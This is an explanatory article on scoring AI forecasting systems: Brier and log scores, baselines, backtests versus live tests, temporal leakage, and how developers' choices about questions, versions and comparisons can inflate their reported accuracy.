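# Who should score the forecasts of a developer's own AI system

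## What does scoring a forecast involve?

Forecasting an event means assigning it a probability before anyone knows whether it will happen, such as a 30% chance that a government will fall by June. Several companies now have AI systems that do this and publish figures for their accuracy. The most ambitious figures compare the systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. In November 2025 a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater announced that its system had matched them. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) calls this, to the best of the group's knowledge, the first work that "verifiably achieves expert-level forecasting at scale". The group had built the system, run it and computed its score themselves. Lightning Rod's July 2026 post, *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, similarly places the company's own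 model within the superforecasters' range, but on a leaderboard that another organisation runs.

Both claims are plausible. The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests between AI systems ("bots") and professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, on a scale where 0 means a tie. A gap that small could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Alexander (2026) wrote in November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. Unlike when the two sides were far apart, a slightly generous scorer could now change which one comes out ahead.

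### From a question to a probability

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a forecasting agent as any system in which a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) contributes to a scored prediction about something nobody has yet observed. The prediction may be a number, a category or a range of outcomes with probabilities attached. The definition excludes commentary that nobody could score. Most of the public claims concern the simplest case, a single probability for a yes-or-no question.

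Bridgewater's system produces forecasts in a fairly typical way. Several copies of a language model receive the same question. Each one searches the news, uses what it finds to search further, and ends with a probability and a written line of reasoning. The copies often disagree, because one missed an article or anchored on the wrong base rate (the frequency of similar events in the past). Another copy, the supervisor, then reviews all the reasoning, runs extra searches on the disputed points and produces one combined probability. Finally, a statistical correction called Platt scaling moves that probability away from 50%. Alur and colleagues added this step because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%. For an event with a true probability of 85%, the raw output might be 60%. Other developers build similar systems. The one in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic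 Beliefs* (2026) averages five runs per question and recalibrates the result.

For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system answered 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of $8. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the wording. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can score any of these answers before 2040. Even then, one outcome would reveal little about their accuracy, since an event with a 7% chance does sometimes happen. Measuring accuracy requires many questions and a rule for combining the results.

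### The Brier score and honest probabilities

The usual rule comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it in 1950, and in its present form it is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a system gives three events probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and the first happens while the other two do not:

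- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09
- (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36

The sum is 0.49, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of 0.163. Nearly three quarters of the total comes from the last forecast, the only one on the wrong side of 50%. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, and one who names probabilities at random averages 0.33. Perfect foresight scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong answer every time scores 1. (Brier's own formula adds up the error on "yes" and the error on "no", so his figures run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as today's.)

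The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The three forecasts above average 0.50 on this score, compared with 0.69 for always saying 50%. It penalizes overconfidence much more heavily than the Brier score does, since a forecaster who gives an event no chance receives an infinite penalty if it happens.

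Why square the difference, when one could just take its size? The reason is a problem that bothered Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*: forecasters who know how they will be graded may start "playing the system" and write down something other than what they think. Take a forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance. If the penalty were the plain difference, an honest 0.7 would cost 0.42 on average, while a dishonest 1.0 would cost only 0.30. She would do best to exaggerate. With squared differences the honest forecast costs 0.21 on average, and both 1.0 (which costs 0.30) and a timid 0.5 (0.25) do worse. In general, if her true belief is *q* and she reports *p*, her expected Brier score is

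*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

She cannot change the second term. The first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so she gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if honest probabilities give the best expected score, and "strictly proper" if any other probabilities give a worse one (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper.

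This guarantee covers only the choice of a probability for a question that is already on the list and will certainly count. It does not protect against someone deciding afterwards which questions were on the list.

A score also combines two qualities that are better examined separately. The first is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% should happen. Brier checked this for 85 rain forecasts and found the forecasters far too sure of rain. When they put its chance at 80% or more, it rained half the time. That kind of error is fairly easy to correct, for example with Platt scaling. But in a town where it rains on three days in ten, anyone can be perfectly calibrated by saying 30% every morning, and that forecast would never help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The second quality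 is sharpness, Gneiting and Raftery's term for probabilities close to 0 or 1. A good forecaster is as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. Both qualities count towards the Brier score, so a developer who publishes only a calibration chart has left out sharpness.

### Compared with what?

Nobody can tell from the number alone whether the 0.163 in the example above is a good score, because scores also depend on how predictable the questions are. The best possible forecast that a fair coin will land heads is 50%, which scores 0.25. The best possible forecast that a fair die will land on six is one in six, which scores 0.139 on average. The second score looks far better, and even beats 0.163, though neither forecast requires special knowledge. "Percentage right" has the same problem, since it can reach 100 on questions such as whether the sun will rise. Gneiting and Raftery write that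 scores are directly comparable if they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

Whether Bridgewater's system beat the market price depended on which set of questions was scored. On 76 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, the system scored 0.0753 and beat the market price, which scored 0.0965. The company also assembled a harder set of 1,610 questions from a prediction market, a site where people bet on events and the price of a bet works as a probability. On that set the system scored 0.1258 and lost to the market price, which scored 0.1106. The system had the market price to work from when it answered the ForecastBench questions. Without it, the system scored 0.085 on them, still ahead of the market but by less.

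A score needs a baseline, which is another forecast of the same questions. A common way to include the baseline is a skill score, which for the Brier score is one minus the ratio of the system's score to the baseline's. A skill score of 1 means the forecasts were perfect, 0 means the system did as well as the baseline, and a negative value means it did worse. Bridgewater's Brier score of 0.1258 gives a skill score of about +0.50 against always forecasting 50% and −0.14 against the market price, and a press release could correctly report either figure.

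The choice among human baselines matters just as much. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tested language models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that the best of them seemed to beat the human crowd but clearly lost to a group of superforecasters. Someone could cite that result to claim either that AI forecasts better than humans or that it forecasts worse. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, a post on its own forecasting bot, the Center for AI Safety explained that by "superhuman" it meant accuracy at around the level of a crowd. That is a fairly strong baseline, since a crowd's combined forecast usually beats those of most of its members, but a reader who sees "superhuman" probably thinks of the best humans.

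Human baselines also go out of date. The leaderboard Lightning Rod relied on last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the AI systems now answer different questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* warns that the comparison rests on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time. Hatch makes the same objection more strongly in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. His firm sells human forecasts, so he has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes the facts behind his objection and has planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

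### Live tests and backtests

A developer can evaluate a forecasting system with a live test or a backtest. In a live test, the system's forecasts go on record before anyone knows the outcomes. In a backtest, the events have already happened, but the system is supposed to use only information from before some earlier date.

Backtests are popular because they can score many forecasts quickly. A developer who changes the search step can have scores for a thousand old questions the next day, whereas a live test of the same change may take months. But in a backtest, information from after the cut-off date may reach the model, a problem known as temporal leakage. The model may have learned the outcome in training, or a search may return a later article. A live test rules this out because the outcome is not yet known when the model makes its forecast. However, live tests usually cover fewer questions,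 so luck has a larger effect on the result.

The same benchmark can be used for a live test or a backtest. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) designed *ForecastBench* as a live test, with questions that have no known answer when the forecasts are submitted. Bridgewater's headline result used questions from that benchmark, but the company ran its system on them after the events, which makes the result a backtest. Bridgewater disclosed this, checked for leaks, and added a small live test on open markets, where its system was "highly competitive" with the market price. As late as May 2026, Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) dismissed every outside claim of parity with the best humans because the claims rested on backtests and nobody had reproduced them live. That summer's live results, with their gap of 0.26 points, have since answered most of this objection. It was fair at the time, and it is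 still fair against any single company whose only evidence is a backtest.

Even in a live test, the developer can still influence the scoring. A company can record honest forecasts all year and then decide in December which ones to talk about.

### Seven jobs

An evaluation involves seven separate jobs between the idea for a question and the published accuracy figure, and different people can do each of them. For example, an invented company, Larkfield, might want to announce that its system forecasts as well as superforecasters.

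| Job | In Larkfield's hands | In someone else's hands |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the questions | Staff draft 400 questions on elections and commodity prices | A forecasting site has already written them for its own users |
| Choosing which questions count | Staff drop 150 that they find ambiguous | An outsider draws 250 at random, and all of them count |
| Recording the forecasts with a date | The forecasts sit in a company database that staff can edit | The system sends each forecast to an outside server before a deadline |
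| Resolving, i.e. deciding what happened | An employee reads the news and marks each question yes or no | An outside judge decides, following criteria from before the forecast |
| Computing the score | A company analyst picks the measure and the baseline and does the sums | An outsider does so, with the measure and baseline fixed in advance |
| Publishing | Larkfield issues a report if it likes the result | The outsider posts the result on a set date, good or bad |
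| Paying | Larkfield covers the cost | A foundation or a public body covers it |

Self-scoring, in the broad sense, means that the developer controls one or more of the first six jobs, so it comes in degrees, and mixed arrangements are normal. For Bridgewater's harder question set, a prediction market supplied the underlying questions and their outcomes, and the company chose which questions counted. It kept politics, economics and technology, left out sports and weather, and dropped markets that had been open for less than a week or had fewer than 5,000 contracts traded. That left 322 questions, and the company put each to its system as of five different dates, for 1,610 in all. It also ran the forecasts, computed the scores and wrote the report. The company's choices made the test harder, and it reported that it lost to the market price, so nothing about them looks self-serving. But even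 complete trust in the market's outcomes gives a reader reason to trust only one of the seven jobs.

It matters who does each job because model developers have a financial incentive to exaggerate their accuracy, as Karger and colleagues observe. They add that some fudging is easy to spot, but subtler manipulation is harder to catch. Problems are much easier to detect in some jobs than in others. If Larkfield's analyst gets the average wrong, anyone with the forecasts and the outcomes can recalculate it in a spreadsheet. If Larkfield dropped a question in the second week because the forecast was going badly, the published file will contain no trace of it, and recalculating the average will give the same figure as the press release.

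Paying differs from the other jobs because the payer need not handle any forecasts or outcomes. Larkfield could hire an outside firm to do all of the first six jobs, but the firm would still know that Larkfield was its customer and might hire another firm the next year if the score was disappointing.

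## How can a developer's score flatter without a false number?

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, records forecasts on 100 questions and gets an average Brier score of 0.12, for a total of 12. On five of the questions the system scored 0.6 each, the penalty for putting about 77% on the wrong answer. An employee rereads those five, decides that the wording was ambiguous and removes them. The total falls by 3 to 9, and the average over the remaining 95 questions is 0.095. The score has improved by about a fifth, even though the report states every forecast, outcome and sum correctly.

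The employee may be right about the wording. Many forecasting questions are ambiguous, and people dispute outcomes on the largest prediction markets too. But staff have much more reason to reread a question when they dislike the result. If they had checked for ambiguous wording before anyone knew the outcomes, they could not have singled out the questions on which the system did badly.

Dropping a system's worst questions can also distort its comparison with a baseline on the same questions. Suppose the market price averaged 0.11 on all 100 questions, beating Larkfield's system. On the five bad questions the market was also wrong, but less so, and scored 0.3 on each. Without those five, the market's average falls to 0.100, and Larkfield's system wins with 0.095. A bigger test would not fix this, because dropping the worst 5% of 10,000 questions distorts the average just as much as dropping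 the worst 5% of 100.

### Answering only some of the questions

A developer can get a similar effect by never answering the questions that are hard to predict. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which half the events are coin tosses and half have a 5% chance of happening. A forecaster who knows only these base rates scores 0.25 on the first half and 0.0475 on the second, for an average of 0.149. If she answers only the questions about rare events, she scores 0.0475 and looks about three times as good.

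The standard remedy is to compare each forecaster with the others on the same question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracted the average score on each question and divided by the spread. Metaculus's peer score similarly measures how much better a forecaster did than the other participants, with zero meaning they matched the others' average. A forecaster then gains nothing by picking easy questions, because the others find them easy too.

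However, this does not remove the luck in a short record. In the tournament that Metaculus ran in spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. FutureSearch's bot answered 51 of them. Its average peer score would have put it in the top five, but Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their scores, and by that measure it came 41st. The bot may have been excellent or lucky. The winner, GreeneiBot2, answered 288 questions and averaged 18.9, give or take 3.7. With the same spread of scores, the average of a bot that answered 51 questions would have a margin of about 9 either way.

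Ranking by total discourages skipping because an unanswered question adds zero. A bot that usually beats the others by 18 points loses 18 points, on average, each time it skips a question. FutureSearch's bot would have needed to average more than 73 points on 51 questions to match the tenth-place bot's total of 3,750. A bot gains by skipping a question only if it would probably do worse than the others on it. But a total also depends on how many questions a bot answers, so 41st place is a poor estimate of how well FutureSearch's bot forecasts.

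Other organizers fill in the missing forecasts. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a tournament that gave latecomers the group's median score for the days they had missed, which has much the same effect as Metaculus's zero. ForecastBench is stricter, requiring models to answer 95% of the questions and entering a 50% forecast for any they skip. A skipped question therefore scores 0.25, and skipping helps a system only if its own forecast is expected to score worse than that.

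### The best of ten versions

How much a developer gains by testing several versions and reporting the best depends on how much luck affects a single average score. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the difference between their average Brier scores over *N* questions has a standard deviation of at most δ/√*N*. For a system that typically differs from its baseline by 0.15, the standard deviation on 100 questions is at most 0.15/√100 = 0.015.

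Now suppose Larkfield builds ten versions, each exactly as good as the baseline. Any lead a version shows is noise, with a standard deviation of 0.015. The ten leads average about zero, but the largest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 0.015 = 0.023. If Larkfield announces its best version's lead, it can therefore expect to report 0.023 for a system with no advantage. The expected lead would be 0.008 with two versions and 0.028 with twenty, so most of the gain comes from the first few versions.

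This assumes that the versions err independently, which they rarely do. Versions of one system tend to share a language model and a news source, so they make many of the same mistakes. Luck that all ten share raises or lowers their scores together and does nothing to separate the winner from the rest. If the leads have a correlation of ρ, the expected lead of the best version shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ):

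| Correlation between versions | Expected lead of the best of ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.023 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0 |

An outsider usually doesn't know how many versions a developer tested or how correlated they were. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate how many hidden versions a published lead could survive. Their reference case is 27, the number of private versions Meta tested on a chatbot leaderboard before one release. Depending on the correlation, 27 related versions required the same winning margin as 5 to 19 independent ones.

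Developers can easily overestimate the correlation between the scores of similar models. Yang and Chen trained five variants of one small model, which mostly got the same test items right and wrong (a correlation of about 0.9), but the variants' overall scores had a correlation of only 0.46. The overall score gave equal weight to two tests, and the shorter one, with 9% of the items, produced 91% of the random variation. A developer who assumes its variants are all basically the same model may be leaving much more room for luck than it thinks.

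A developer's score can flatter without bad intentions. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, and reran them with many plausible prompts. Most published scores were above the median of the reruns. The paper notes that a developer may simply have reported the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

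Selection also inflates the top score on a leaderboard where every competitor enters one system and hides nothing, because first place goes partly to luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this effect added between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points to the winning scores on 14 AI benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

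A developer can easily fix this problem by choosing the winner on one set of questions and reporting its score on another, because the winner's good luck on the first set does not carry over. Larkfield can test a hundred versions on old questions, provided that the score it publishes comes from new ones.

### Choosing the comparison afterwards

Bridgewater's system looked good or bad depending on the baseline, and the choice of measure can reverse a result too. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question on whether each will become pope. One forecaster gives everybody 1%. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. The first is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in a hundred of her 1% forecasts came true. The second looks badly calibrated, because one in five of her 10% forecasts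 came true, but she knew more about the conclave and her Brier score is better (0.0085 compared with 0.0099). A developer would publish whichever measure favored its system, which would be a calibration chart for the first forecaster and Brier scores for the second.

Choosing when to stop is probably the hardest of these choices to notice. Suppose Larkfield's system is exactly as good as the market price, and an analyst checks the results after every ten questions, ready to announce the first statistically significant lead. The chance of finding one by luck is 2.5% for a single check and nearly 10% over ten checks. If the analyst stops at question 60 and writes "we tested the system on 60 questions", a reader can't know about the earlier checks or the plan to go on to 100.

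Comparing scores from different dates can mislead, even when nobody chose the dates to flatter. In April 2026 superforecasters led AI on ForecastBench's market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where higher is better. By August AI led by 76.6 to 75.6. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, traced the fall in the human score and found that the superforecasters' accuracy relative to the market had not changed. They had made their forecasts once, in 2024. ForecastBench converts accuracy into an index that also depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is, and the pool had become harder. This conversion lowers everyone's index, so it cannot explain why an AI system overtook the humans. But someone who compared the April figure for humans with the August figure for AI would get 80.3 against 76.6 and wrongly conclude that the humans were still ahead, even though both numbers were correct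 when ForecastBench published them.

### Betting on one scenario

The forecasts discussed so far have been honest, but a developer that mainly wants to come first can do better by submitting probabilities it does not believe. This is consistent with the earlier result that the Brier score rewards honesty, because that result concerns the expected score, and gambling can improve the chance of finishing first even though it worsens the expected score.

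Many questions about a given year depend on the same few events, such as a presidential election. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin flip. If the coin lands heads, each event on the list has a two-thirds chance of happening, and if tails, a one-third chance. A forecaster who cannot see the coin should say 50% every time, which scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who assumes heads says two thirds every time. She scores 0.222 on average if she is right about the coin and 0.333 if she is wrong, or 0.278 overall. Her expected score is worse, but on a long list of questions she has about an even chance of beating the honest forecaster. If another contestant bets on tails, the honest forecaster will almost never come first.

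A developer with two entries could use them to bet on opposite sides. One would almost certainly beat the honest forecast, and the company could publicize that one. Reporting only the best of several entries is most effective when, as here, the entries fail in opposite circumstances.

Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who had tried to "deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". They are unsure whether language models do anything similar, since the models' forecasts are not very consistent with one another. But selection can produce the same result without a strategy. Among many systems with different biases, the one whose bias happened to suit that year's events will score highest.

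First place in a single tournament is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in large contests less accurate forecasters can win even when their errors are independent. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions, where the contestants' typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate one never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the true probabilities, so they got nearly the same score. The mediocre ones' scores varied more, and a few of them had errors that mostly pointed towards what happened. Aldous calls his model over-simplified. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to err in the same direction. Also, when he made even the best contestants fairly inaccurate, the better ones did win more often.

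Adding more questions about the same year does not stop a lucky guess about an election from raising the score, since the questions all depend on that election. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, so that any one election affects only one period.

### How many questions are enough?

The number of questions needed depends on the size of the difference one hopes to detect. If *d* is the true difference in average Brier score and σ is the standard deviation of the difference on a single question, the requirement is

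*n* ≥ ((1.645 + 0.84) × σ / *d*)².

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate *n* for forecasts that typically differ from the market price by 0.15, on events about as uncertain as a coin toss. In that case σ is also 0.15, and the formula becomes *n* ≈ 0.139/*d*². Halving the difference quadruples the number of questions needed, from about 348 for a difference of 0.02 to about 1,392 for 0.01.

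A system that stays closer to the market price has less noise in its lead, but also a smaller possible lead. If its forecasts differ from the price by 0.05 and are always exactly right, it will beat the market by only 0.05² = 0.0025, and confirming a lead that small would take about 2,500 questions.

By this standard, many published comparisons are small. Alur and colleagues used 76 ForecastBench questions, which could reliably reveal a difference no smaller than about 0.043 if σ was 0.15. Bridgewater's system, without access to the market price, beat that price by 0.0115. The company's harder set of 1,610 questions would seem large enough if the questions were independent, as the formula assumes, but every five forecasts share one outcome. For detecting small differences, the set is probably worth much closer to its 322 underlying questions than to 1,610.

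A larger sample also reduces the gain from reporting the best version, but slowly. With 1,392 questions, the best of ten independent and equally good versions would still lead by about 0.006 on average, more than half of the 0.01 the test was meant to detect.

### Who can take these choices away?

A developer loses some of these choices when an outsider runs the test. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe one such test in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. The organizers publish 500 questions at midnight, and teams have 24 hours to submit their forecasts. A day later the forecasts are public, and after 50 days the system enters the main ranking. The developer cannot drop a question, skip the hard ones with little penalty or change the scoring method.

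The other way to remove choices is advance registration, in which the developer publishes the questions, the measure and the planned analysis before anyone knows the results. This requires a dated public document that the developer cannot edit, but no outside scorer.

| Choice | An outsider scores | The developer registers in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping questions | Removed | Anyone can spot a missing question |
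| Answering only some | Removed, or made costly | Anyone can spot the gaps |
| Reporting the best version | Remains if a developer can enter several | Removed if the plan names one version |
| Picking the baseline, measure or date | Remains in the developer's own publicity | Removed |
| Betting on one scenario | Remains | Remains, unless the plan covers several periods |

For the third and fourth rows, an outside scorer needs help from registration. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that three entries from one company, Torchcast, were at the top of ForecastBench's preliminary ranking in July 2026. Nothing is wrong with that, but the best of three entries has had three chances to be lucky. Organizers can limit the number. The European weather centre ECMWF allows each team three models in its AI contest, according to its *Submitting Forecasts*, and Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting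 Benchmark Series* allowed one prize-eligible bot per user. A limit on prizes is weaker than a limit on entries, however, and two bots named Preseen finished second and fifth in that tournament. No organizer can stop a company from announcing whichever entry, baseline and date suit it best, so only the company can rule this out, by naming its choices beforehand.

Dominus's analysis of ForecastBench illustrates how luck can make a few of many entries look good. He tested whether each of 527 entries had beaten the market price that forecasters could see. Two apparently had: a system from the company Cassi AI and the superforecasters' median forecast. But 437 entries were clearly worse than the market, and if the other 90 were equal to it, about two of them would come out significantly ahead by luck alone. After a correction for the number of tests, no entry had demonstrably beaten the market.

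Dominus argues that the results for the superforecasters and Cassi should be read without the correction, because other people had singled them out weeks before he ran his tests. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out its system for already being ahead on the same leaderboard. Much of the luck that Dominus wanted to rule out could therefore have influenced the choice. Cassi's result could count as a registered test only if it came from forecasts made after July.

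## Can a test on past events show forecasting skill?

Suppose Larkfield fixes its questions, measure and baseline in advance, enters a single version and answers every question. Its score can still be far too good if the system had access to the outcomes. A live test rules this out, but if its questions take three months to resolve, Larkfield gets only about four rounds of improvement a year, compared with one a day in a backtest.

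A clean backtest can use only events from after the model's training data ends and before today, which is a fairly narrow period. Alur and colleagues call this perhaps the biggest challenge in evaluating AI forecasters. The period changes with each new model. A question about the 2024 US election was a fair test for a model trained in 2023, but not for one trained in 2025, whose training data includes the result. Even when the events come from the right period, information about them can reach the system.

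### Questions that give away their answers

Paleka and colleagues consider a developer who runs a backtest in 2025 that includes a question someone might have asked in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 only a "no" could have been confirmed. A system that knows the test takes place in 2025, and that every question in it has a known answer, can work out that the answer is "no" without knowing anything about the Queen's health.

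The same problem arises whenever a developer collects old questions and keeps only those that have resolved. One dataset of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 did not exclude questions such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. By January 2024, that question could only have resolved "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew when they had resolved.

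These shares are small, but so are the differences between the best forecasters. If a system that would have scored 0.18 on such questions by honest forecasting instead got them all exactly right, its average score would improve by about 0.007 in the first dataset and 0.018 in the second. Paleka and colleagues have no proof that any system did this.

Questions that a developer writes from news reports after the events are worse, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One such dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that in October. Even simple statistical classifiers got more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions right.

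Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date. The question about the Queen fails this rule, while a question about who would win an election last November passes. The rule removes many long-range questions, which were already scarce.

### Search engines that ignore the date

In a backtest, the developer usually tells the search engine to return only pages from before the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they fetched about 100 pages from Google, with the date filter set to the day the question opened. They did the same with DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about the answer.

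| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the cut-off | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly hinted at the answer or revealed it | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some of the pages had changed since they first appeared. A database of missile launches dated from 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches until 2023. Other pages showed newer material beside an old article. A list of related stories next to a 2016 article on North Korea mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. The dates on pages were also unreliable. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so a developer who checked the date would still have let it through. A system can also learn the answer from an omission. If a timeline of conflict between the United States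 and Iran runs to 2025 and includes no war, the system can infer that there was no war by 2024.

To measure how leaks affect scores, El Lahib and colleagues gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. When the model saw only pages that leaked nothing about the answer, its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.242. That was about the same as its score with no pages (0.244) and hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. When it saw only pages that revealed the answer or strongly hinted at it, it scored 0.108. Nearly all of its apparent skill on these questions therefore came from leaks.

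An ordinary backtest would probably show a smaller effect. The researchers chose those 93 questions because the search had revealed the answer to each, and they gave the model the leaked pages without the dozens of harmless ones that a real search also returns. The same model had rated the pages, so it may have misread some of them the same way both times, although its ratings mostly agreed with those of human readers.

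Leakage is lower for more recent questions because websites have had less time to update their pages. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

A developer can avoid altered pages by searching a frozen copy of the web, as El Lahib and colleagues recommend. But the order of the search results can also reveal information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a date limit of 2020, Google returned pages about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. FutureSearch has built a backtest with frozen pages, but it still uses Google's current ranking to choose among them. An older or simpler search program would avoid this problem but would probably find worse pages.

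### What the model learned in training

Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish a cutoff date for each model's training data to warn users that later information may be missing, and that the date does not guarantee that all later information is absent. GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023, and when they asked it when President Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, it did not identify a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. This suggests that its training data included information from after the official cutoff, but does not prove it, because newspapers had discussed a possible November meeting in October and the model may have guessed.

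Telling a model to ignore what it knows about past events doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses and about 80 outside sources, cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know the outcomes.

The safest rule is to test a model only on events after its release. Paleka and colleagues think a margin of a few months after the official cutoff might be enough, but developers now release models sooner after the cutoff, so the two rules increasingly allow the same events. Under either rule, a developer has few past events on which to test its newest model.

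### Copying the humans

A system can also find other people's forecasts. Since May 2023, users of the prediction market Manifold have been betting on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasons. A system that finds the market's page can copy the price without knowing the outcome. If its developer then announces that it forecasts as well as the humans on Manifold, the claim is circular, because the system copied their forecast. This can happen in a live test too.

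Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every system the market price and measuring how much each improves on it. Alur and colleagues did something similar with Bridgewater's harder question set. They blocked the largest prediction markets from the system's searches, then combined its forecasts with the market price. The best mixture gave the system about a third of the weight and scored 0.106, better than the 0.111 for the price alone. The system therefore seems to have had some information that the market lacked, unless its advantage came from information published after the forecast date.

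### Why scores alone cannot reveal a leak

Developers often look for leaks by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, it may have memorized them. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized an outcome. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and measured how well it did relative to the human crowd. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score, so an auditor using this check would have wrongly accused all four of leakage.

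The models did better on earlier questions because their training data ended closer to the events. Training data that ends in December says more about conditions in January than about conditions the following June, so a model trained on it will forecast January's events better even if it has seen none of the outcomes. Models that had memorized outcomes would also do better on earlier questions.

Zhang and Stadie prove that no analysis of forecasts and outcomes alone can show whether a good backtest score comes from skill or from leaks. Suppose a model scores 0.10 on a backtest. It may be an excellent forecaster that would score 0.10 without leaks, or it may be no better than someone who always says 50%, with leaks improving its score from 0.25 to 0.10. Both explanations fit the same forecasts and outcomes, and adding more questions would not help tell them apart. The proof also shows that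 equal scores before and after the cutoff are not evidence of a clean backtest, since leaks may be hiding a real difference in skill.

They also work out how much a leak is worth. Suppose that leaked information moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way from the honest probability to the true outcome. With *w* = 0 there is no leak, and with *w* = 1 the model knows the answer. The remaining distance to the outcome is 1 − *w* times what it was. The Brier score squares that distance, so the error shrinks to (1 − *w*)² times the honest error, and the leak saves

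honest error × *w*(2 − *w*).

For example, a model with no leaked information gives a 40% chance to an event that then happens. Its squared error is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. If a leak moves the forecast halfway to the correct answer, to 70%, the error falls by three quarters, to (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Moving the forecast only 30% of the way would still remove about half the error.

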